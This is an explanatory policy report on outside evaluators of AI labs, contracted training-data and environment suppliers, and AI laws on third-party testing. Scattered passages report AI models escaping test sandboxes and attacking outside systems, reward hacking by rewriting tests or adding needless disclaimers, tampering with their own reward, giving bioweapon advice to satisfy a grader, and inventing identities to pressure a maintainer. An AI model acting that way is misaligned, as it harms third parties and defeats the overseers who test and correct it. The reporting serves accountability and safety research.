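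OpenAI rejects this account. It says all three researchers broke its policies more than once, that the misconduct went beyond their work with an evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to embed evaluators. METR declined to comment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say the firings were connected to the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders had seen no more of the evidence than anyone else, and nobody has published enough to settle the dispute.

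The effect on other staff depends less on whose account is right. An employee who can't tell what she may say to an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff needed clear written rules about contact with evaluators. The three researchers' letter says employees no longer knew where they stood.

### What the labs have agreed to

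Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. The company gives METR's six researchers near-employee access, leaves them largely free to publish, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes legally privileged information, the model's architecture and customer data. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

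Anthropic had started from a different position. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had published its proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the limits of its access openly.

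METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after that review, so SecureBio has a reason to keep Anthropic's goodwill while writing it.

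OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

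Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

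The rules on conversations are stricter still. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. After the dismissals, employees on the approved list at least know that they may talk, but a worried employee who isn't on it will find it very difficult to approach an evaluator in confidence.

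### How much assurance this access can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by researchers at many organisations, ranks audits in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. Auditors need more access at higher levels. That access can include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would get more work if labs adopted it.

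At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this level as the best of current practice and a suitable baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company's risks as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

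AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would take fewer of the company's claims for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception. Auditors can't rule out deception using only interviews and documents the company has selected, so they would need enough access to detect missing records. The proposal calls for research and early trials to work out how to reach these levels.

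By these descriptions, METR's access at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, although six people are unlikely to cover a whole company. OpenAI's projects look more like AAL-1 because each covers a narrow subject. The rule on confirming employees' statements also leaves Apollo relying on the company's statements where it can't find other evidence, and AAL-2 is meant to reduce that reliance.

Audits also go out of date. The proposal suggests listing the conditions under which each finding holds and treating the finding as lapsed when those conditions change. A four-month project can't keep checking those conditions for long after it ends, however good its access was.

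### The case for starting with voluntary access

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 22 October 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic has compared it to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw METR's access. METR also has no power to stop a release. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab.

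There is still a reasonable case for starting this way. Nobody yet knows what access an embedded evaluator needs or how it should report, and lawmakers writing a law in September would have had to guess. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. That can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Anthropic's terms also improved during negotiations. METR's later report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research alarmed some people outside the company, so voluntary access can produce uncomfortable findings.

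The weakness of this argument is that the most cooperative lab's behavior is little evidence of how other labs will behave. A lab with something to hide could offer narrower terms, or none, and Altman's pledge had already shrunk considerably by November. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that labs stage only to reassure the public. Voluntary access seems most useful as a trial with an end date, after which someone other than the labs decides which terms worked. It would be much less useful if the labs' early terms became the standard.

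### Testing the remedies

Pooled funding would stop a lab from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work. Labs, perhaps with governments, would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who supports the idea, compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

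But if the fund hires the evaluator, the lab may no longer have a contract that lets it require isolation or prompt notice of incidents. The lab could put those requirements in a separate access agreement, so that an evaluator that fails a safety check is denied access to the model but keeps its funding. This would separate the two kinds of control fairly well, but a lab could still use the access agreement to keep out a critic, so someone other than the lab would have to settle disputes about it.

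If a third body assigned testers to labs, labs could not choose their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes part of the way by proposing standard terms that stop labs from shopping for favourable auditors, an accreditation programme, and a body to oversee auditors. Under full assignment, that body would also choose who examines each lab. The lab could fairly object that it shouldn't answer for the mistakes of a tester it didn't choose. The body would therefore need to check the tester's security first and hear the lab's specific objections, and the lab should be responsible only for the parts of the test it controls. For example, if the lab hosts the test, it would be responsible for the network, and the tester would be responsible for any misuse of the access it was given.

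Rotation would make evaluators less likely to grow close to the people they assess, which is a risk even for government institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with both institutes during critical phases of their work. This contact helps fix weaknesses but could make it harder to write a damning report. An evaluator that must leave on a fixed date also has less reason to please the lab in the hope of staying.

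However, each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems, and each handover exposes unreleased models and secrets to more people. There are also few qualified organisations to rotate among. Rotating individuals within an evaluator would cause less disruption, especially with the waiting periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for people moving between labs and auditors.

Guaranteed publication interferes least with safety, because a lab can control a network without controlling the report about it. Labs have good reason to withhold attack instructions or a password that appears in a log. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove. The published version would keep the evaluator's conclusion and record any serious disagreement and the reasons for redactions. The lab could still correct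 factual errors and supply more evidence.

A right to publish does little if the evaluator censors itself to protect its access. The right would work better if the contract ran for a fixed term, the lab could end it early only for a serious security breach, and the evaluator could then publish the lab's reasons. The lab could still stop a dangerous test immediately, but it could not end the contract because it disliked a finding.

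## Contracted data work

A firm that supplies training data doesn't need an evaluator's independence, because nobody cites its work as an outside check on the lab. So the lab can direct the work as closely as it likes. But faults in the data may not show until a model has been trained on it, and by then it is very hard to tell whose work caused the problem.

### From a specification to a trained model

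The lab first writes a specification of the tasks it wants and how workers should judge an answer. A data company then recruits the workers. Mercor, a San Francisco startup, hires experts in fields from medicine to literature, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) puts the workforce of Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, at 900,000. OpenAI needed only about 40 workers for InstructGPT.

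The workers write sample answers, rank a model's outputs or label text. The data company may pass some of this work to another firm, and it usually checks a portion of the results before delivering them to the lab. The lab filters the data, mixes it with material from other sources and trains on it.

In the method behind InstructGPT, raters rank answers, a second model is trained on those rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The raters' habits therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw. If the guidelines favour answers with citations but the raters have no time to check the citations, the model could learn to cite sources whether or not they exist. Every rater would have followed the guidelines, and the lab might notice the problem only when users complained about invented references.

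Suppliers also buy material that people created for other purposes. The Chinese news site Sina, in *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), reports that Mercor has been looking for startups that have closed or been acquired and offering up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, emails, Slack messages and Zoom recordings. The employees who wrote those messages presumably did not expect a model to train on them.

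Labs can also pass personal data to outside firms. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Training environments

Data companies now also sell training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. An environment might contain a copy of accounting software, a request to correct an invoice, and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. If a coding environment's grader checks only that the tests pass, a model can earn full marks by rewriting the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

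The size of this trade is unclear. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some of these firms also sell environments, but nobody has given a separate figure for those sales.

The same suppliers often serve competing labs. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has built training data and evaluations for "every frontier lab", according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. He also writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that labs and business clients draw on the same experts and evaluation methods. If a supplier sold one faulty environment to several labs, their models could all learn the same bad behavior, much as Irregular's open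 connection affected four labs. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of this yet.

The best public evidence of how often training environments go wrong comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

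In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, and asked the people in charge of each environment to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Flagged environments could return only after they were repaired and re-certified.

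The 10% figure suggests that a lab buying environments in bulk should expect some to be faulty. It can't serve as a fault rate for contracted work, because Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged environments came from suppliers. It also doesn't mean that 10% of the training was harmful, since an unsolvable task may waste computing power without teaching the model to cheat.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, to find out how much damage such environments can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

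This is good evidence that enough bad environments can make a model dangerous. It doesn't show how many are enough, because Anthropic chose all 80 for their flaws, and a normal training run mixes bad environments with many good ones. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training contributed to the summer's break-ins but has not shown which ones. A contractor's grading mistake could therefore have played some part in harm to a stranger without anyone being able to prove it.

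### Who notices a fault

When Claude broke into a real database, investigators could start with a victim, a date and a transcript. A bad rating leaves no comparable trail. It does little harm by itself, and by the time a model misbehaves, the lab may have paid the supplier and the workers may have moved on. Bovens's forum would struggle even to identify whom to question.

Workers are usually the first who could notice a problem, but they have little chance of reaching the lab. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, drawing on reporting by New York Magazine, describes Mercor workers who did not know whose model they were training and whose contracts often ended without warning. Workers in this position can complain only to the data company, and they may fear losing their next contract if they do. They might also be unsure that anything is wrong, since a strange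 answer key could be deliberate.

Labs can also miss problems in work they do themselves. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic could discover this by checking its own records, but a lab that receives only finished data from a supplier can't see which warnings the supplier's managers ignored.

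### Mercor, Scale AI and Sama

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials and was removed within hours of its discovery. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Nolan could not confirm this.

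Soon after the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The labs had their own secrets to protect, because a supplier's files can reveal how a lab trains its models and which weaknesses it is trying to fix.

The workers had to go to court, and by 23 April they had filed at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The suits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also accuse Mercor of sharing worker-monitoring data with clients and of training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

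Mercor lost its work for Meta because of the breach, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors still valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value a year earlier. Mercor has more than 100 customers and demand is growing fast, so a lab can't rely on the threat of leaving to keep such a supplier careful.

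Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which gave it a large stake in a company that other labs had trusted with their training plans. The specifications a lab gives a data contractor would be useful to a competitor because they show what the lab thinks its model does badly. The other labs had no say in the sale, though they could take their work elsewhere.

Scale's workers have found a way to pursue complaints outside the company, at least about privacy. Euronews reports that in October 2026 the campaign group noyb announced complaints against Scale over how Outlier tracks workers. European privacy regulators can investigate such complaints and impose fines, but they are much less likely to examine whether Outlier's instructions produce good training data.

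The best-known older case is Sama's work labelling text for OpenAI in Kenya. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers earning less than $2 an hour had read passages about sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter against such content. Some described lasting distress. The companies also disagreed about a separate project to collect images, some in categories illegal in the United States. Sama said OpenAI had added those categories in later instructions, and OpenAI called it a miscommunication. Anthropic and Irregular also gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

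Sama is now liquidating and blames lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Anyone with a claim against it will have to compete with its other creditors, so it matters whether they can also sue the client. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Facebook moderators who had worked through Sama could sue Meta in Kenya. That case concerned moderation, but workers who label AI training data through a contractor could face the same question.

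### The right to object to a subcontractor

European law already gives clients some control over who else handles their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If a lab sends European users' chats to a data company for rating, the lab is normally the controller and the data company is the processor.

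Under article 28, the processor can't bring in another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general. With specific authorisation, the lab approves each subcontractor by name. With general authorisation, the lab agrees to subcontracting in advance, and the data company must tell the lab about any planned addition or replacement so that the lab has a chance to object.

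The second arrangement is weaker than it sounds. Article 28 doesn't set a notice period or the consequences of an objection, so the contract has to set both. Under many contracts, a client that objects can only leave. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, allows the parties to treat silence as agreement once the notice period ends. A lab that never reads the notices may therefore approve every subcontractor without knowing it.

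The article also requires the data company to bind its subcontractor to the same data protection duties, and the company remains fully liable to the lab if the subcontractor fails to meet them. The company's contract with the lab must restrict it to documented instructions, allow audits and inspections, and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. Breaches can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

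This applies only to personal data. Chats and a failed startup's emails would usually count, but a chemistry problem or an invoice for a fictional customer would not. The right to object under article 28 also depends on the supplier acting for the client. If Mercor buys a startup's archive on its own account and later sells it to labs, Mercor is probably a controller, and the labs would have no right under that article to object to the firms that helped prepare the archive.

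The rule would not cover some of the problems in these cases even if personal data were involved. Article 28 did not require Mercor to announce that it used LiteLLM, because LiteLLM was software and not a subcontractor. Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale added no subcontractor either, and neither did Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune, an AI-training startup that Mercor's own chief executive had backed, according to Dina.

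A similar rule for AI training would need to cover anything a lab trains on, personal or not, including the graders inside environments. It should apply to firms, not individual freelancers, since no lab could usefully review thousands of names. It would also have to cover changes of ownership and let the lab find out whether the supplier sells the same environment to others. For sensitive work, such as biology tasks or tests involving hacking, the lab's silence should count as a refusal. Routine labelling could go ahead unless the lab objected.

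Such a rule would still give rights only to the lab. It would help a careful lab control its suppliers but would not oblige the lab to explain its choice of supplier to anyone. Sending the same notices to a regulator would start to fill that gap, as financial firms' registers of contracts do under DORA.

### What each safeguard would have caught

Acceptance testing, in which the lab checks a delivery before training on it, would have helped most with faulty environments. It also takes fairly little work when faults are common. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 environments and 100 are faulty. A lab that thoroughly tests 30 chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty environment, which gives it good reason to send the batch back. But it will find only about three of the 100, so if it repairs those and accepts the rest, about 97 faulty environments will enter training.

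A tester can find a broken task by trying to solve it. Loopholes in graders are harder to find, and a more capable model may later discover one that the tester missed, so the lab also needs to watch for cheating during training. Acceptance testing would not have prevented the theft of Mercor's data, and it would have come too late to protect Sama's workers, who had read the material before OpenAI received the labels.

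Provenance records would have helped most with tracing data. For each item, a record could identify its maker and source, the version of the instructions, and the training runs that used it. When a lab found a faulty grader, it could pull every other environment from the same maker. Records would also help settle the claim that Mercor trained clients' models on other companies' material. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends that companies consider timestamping scraped data when they collect it and validating it before training. The same steps would suit data from suppliers. But detailed records about workers give thieves more to steal, so the records should identify workers by code and the supplier should keep the names separately.

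Sama's workers knew what they were reading long before OpenAI could have learned about it from the finished data, so a way to report problems would probably have helped them most. An incident at Meta in June 2026 shows how reporting can work for employees. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) describes a programme that collected detailed data on employees' activity at work to train AI, and left some of it visible across the company. According to *Компанията, която се превърна в Big Brother за служителите си*, on Money.bg, a Bulgarian site that relays Reuters, Meta paused the programme after an employee filed a high-priority incident report. More than 1,000 employees had already signed a petition against the programme, but the petition had not stopped it.

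That employee knew who ran the programme and had a formal way to report the problem, but a Mercor worker may have neither. A lab could put a report button on every task page that sends messages straight to its own staff, without revealing its name to the worker. It would also need to stop the data company from dropping people who use the button. Some reports would be mistaken, but workers are well placed to spot instructions that make no sense, and they would see the problem before any model was trained on the results.

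If labs had published their suppliers' names, workers and regulators would have known which labs to approach. Disclosure alone would have prevented little, because Mercor would still have used LiteLLM and Sama's workers would still have read the same passages. A public list would also show hackers which suppliers to target, so a confidential register seems safer, provided that workers can still find out which lab their project is for when they need to complain.

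None of the four would have stopped the Mercor breach. Stopping it required ordinary security, such as checking new versions of outside software before installing them. A lab can also limit what thieves could take by having the supplier delete finished projects promptly, as article 28 already requires for personal data. The supplier would need to do the same for records about workers on its own initiative, and could start by collecting fewer screenshots.

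## What AI laws require of labs that use outside testers

European privacy law gives a lab some control over the subcontractors that handle personal data for it. Laws written for advanced AI do much less about the contractors that test models. They differ on whether a lab must have outside testing and on what standards the tester must meet. None of them makes the lab expressly responsible for the tester's conduct or gives anyone a say before the lab hires the tester.

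### Auditing a lab and testing a model

Legislators use phrases like "third-party assessment" for two different jobs. An audit checks whether a lab follows the law and its own procedures, while a test examines what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a lab promises to check whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor would ask for the records and confirm that executives saw the results in time. A tester would ask the model questions about biological weapons. A lab could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if its procedures allowed it, or fail the audit even though its model is harmless.

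Audits are easier to write into law than tests of models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so a statute that prescribed a particular test might prescribe a bad one. Auditors, however, have decades of practice at checking records. But a law that covers only audits would not cover Irregular's work, because Irregular tests models.

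### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the leading labs' best models. Under article 55 they must evaluate those models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The article does not specify who should do the testing, so a lab can comply with the Act itself using only its own staff. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

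The requirement to use outsiders comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but a lab that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to testing it themselves. A lab is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. A lab that uses this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Labs might use it often, because there are few evaluators and they have little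 spare time.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect the lab's confidential information. These standards are sensible, but they mainly protect the lab's secrets. An evaluator could protect a model from theft and still connect its test network to the internet.

The Code also bars labs from storing or analysing an evaluator's exchanges with the model without the evaluator's express permission. A signatory that wants to search old transcripts for break-ins, as Anthropic did, should get that permission in the contract.

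Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself if the lab's documents are not enough to determine whether the lab has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint experts who are independent of any AI company. This would be a true third-party test, because the lab would choose neither the tester nor the terms. But the Commission is not required to run one, and its experts would need a secure test environment as much as Irregular did.

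### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When the developer releases a model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab could arguably comply by stating that it uses no outside evaluators.

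California enacted two more laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms that the act does not require any developer "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit".

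An IVO can charge the lab market rates, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and the lab can't control its conclusions. The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation. If Irregular had been an IVO, it might have lost its designation over its open connection, but labs could have kept hiring it.

Early drafts of SB 813 would have given labs a strong legal incentive to hire an outside body to certify their models. One draft made a certificate for the model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final act makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim. That seems an improvement, because a lab should not be able to avoid liability by paying for a certificate.

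The companion act, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone must register with the state before selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The act defines this as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 used the same term for an audit of whether the model itself met minimum safety requirements, but legislators replaced that definition. A firm that only tests whether a model can hack therefore doesn't need to register.

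Registered auditors can't audit anything they designed or built for the client. They must keep their evidence for at least 10 years, and their reports must describe any material gaps in the access they had. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the lab during the audit. An earlier draft also banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final act doesn't, so an auditor can still hope to be hired by the lab once the report is finished.

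Neither act includes the safe harbour for third-party evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2025. Such a rule could protect an academic from being sued for testing a public model in good faith. The governor's expert group is due to report in November 2026 and could recommend adding this protection or extending the auditors' rules to firms that test models.

### Illinois and New York

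Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audits are due from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must assess the lab's internal controls as well as its compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that auditors must be free of financial conflicts, and that the lab must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

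Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act's requirement for "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" and says it refers to the section on safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads it similarly. Skadden describes an audit of all the developer's obligations under the act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also refers to the act's requirements in general. Under the narrower reading, an auditor might never check whether the lab had reported its incidents.

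Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. The audit could cover a lab's contractors, but only where the lab has made promises about them. Suppose a lab's framework requires a connection test before every outside evaluation, and the lab commissioned 60 evaluations last year. The auditor could ask for 60 test results and report that 12 were missing. If the framework does not mention contractors' networks, the auditor may have nothing to compare the lab's conduct with, even if every network was open. Anthropic has published containment practices for its partners, and an auditor could check them if Anthropic wrote them into its framework.

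Earlier drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included an audit provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the state dropped it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

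The remaining requirements are close to those in California's SB 53. As introduced in January, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe its use of third parties "in detail" and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It also bars the developer from making materially misleading claims about following its framework. A lab that published strict rules for testers and then ignored them could therefore break the law. Cautious legal departments have a reason to promise little, since publishing no such rules carries no comparable risk.

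### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to control its models' behaviour and to have both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check those controls. A committee of independent directors will oversee the work and receive reports from all of them.

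All four labs whose models broke out of Irregular's tests signed the accord, and its wording fits those incidents unusually well. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies' controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment makes no exception for models that a contractor is using. But nobody can enforce it, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

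In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a lab or what independence requires. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging. California's AB 1405 will forbid this from 2029, but only in audits of compliance with state law.

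Schellman sells AI assurance of this kind, so it would benefit if labs had to hire accredited assessors. Strict accreditation could also shut out small research groups that understand models better than most auditors. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither background is enough on its own. Her main complaint still looks right, because Anthropic could presumably meet the accord as it stands by pointing to either METR or Accenture, although the two have very different skills and business ties.

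### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Outside testing of models | Responsibility for the tester's conduct | Standards for outsiders | A say before the lab outsources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Optional for the lab, though the Commission can run its own | No specific rule | Only for experts the Commission appoints | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | No specific rule | Expertise, security and confidentiality | None, but the lab explains its choice afterwards |
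| California SB 53 | Optional, with disclosure | No specific rule | None | None |
| California SB 813 | Optional | No specific rule, though an audit does not excuse the lab | Criteria for bodies that want a state designation | None on a lab's choice |
| California AB 1405 | Not covered | No specific rule | Strict for compliance auditors from 2029 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Optional, but a yearly compliance audit is compulsory from 2028 | No specific rule | Expertise and independence for auditors | None |
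| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with disclosure | No specific rule | None | None |
| White House accord | Promises an outside check of controls | Only a general statement that companies are responsible for their own technology | None | None |

Most of the statutory duties fall on the developer, so a lab could not excuse a missing framework by blaming a contractor. But none of the instruments expressly requires a lab to keep a contractor's test contained. The closest requirements protect the model itself. New York, for instance, requires the framework to describe how the lab stops outsiders from taking or altering the weights of unreleased models. That would matter if a contractor leaked a model, but no weights leaked in Irregular's tests.

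### Would any of them have covered the break-ins?

Of the three state safety laws, only SB 53 was in force when models broke out of Irregular's tests between January and May. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but its definition almost certainly excludes what happened. An incident qualifies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury after a lab loses control of a model or its weights, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The most harmful of the break-ins exposed several hundred rows of live data, far below that threshold. New York's law uses nearly the same definition.

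A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This rule would not have covered the model in the British institute's tests that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, because it was not deceiving its developer.

High thresholds keep a small state office from having to handle too many minor reports. But the break-ins were useful warnings because they did so little damage, and regulators can't learn from incidents like these if the law requires reports only after a billion-dollar loss.

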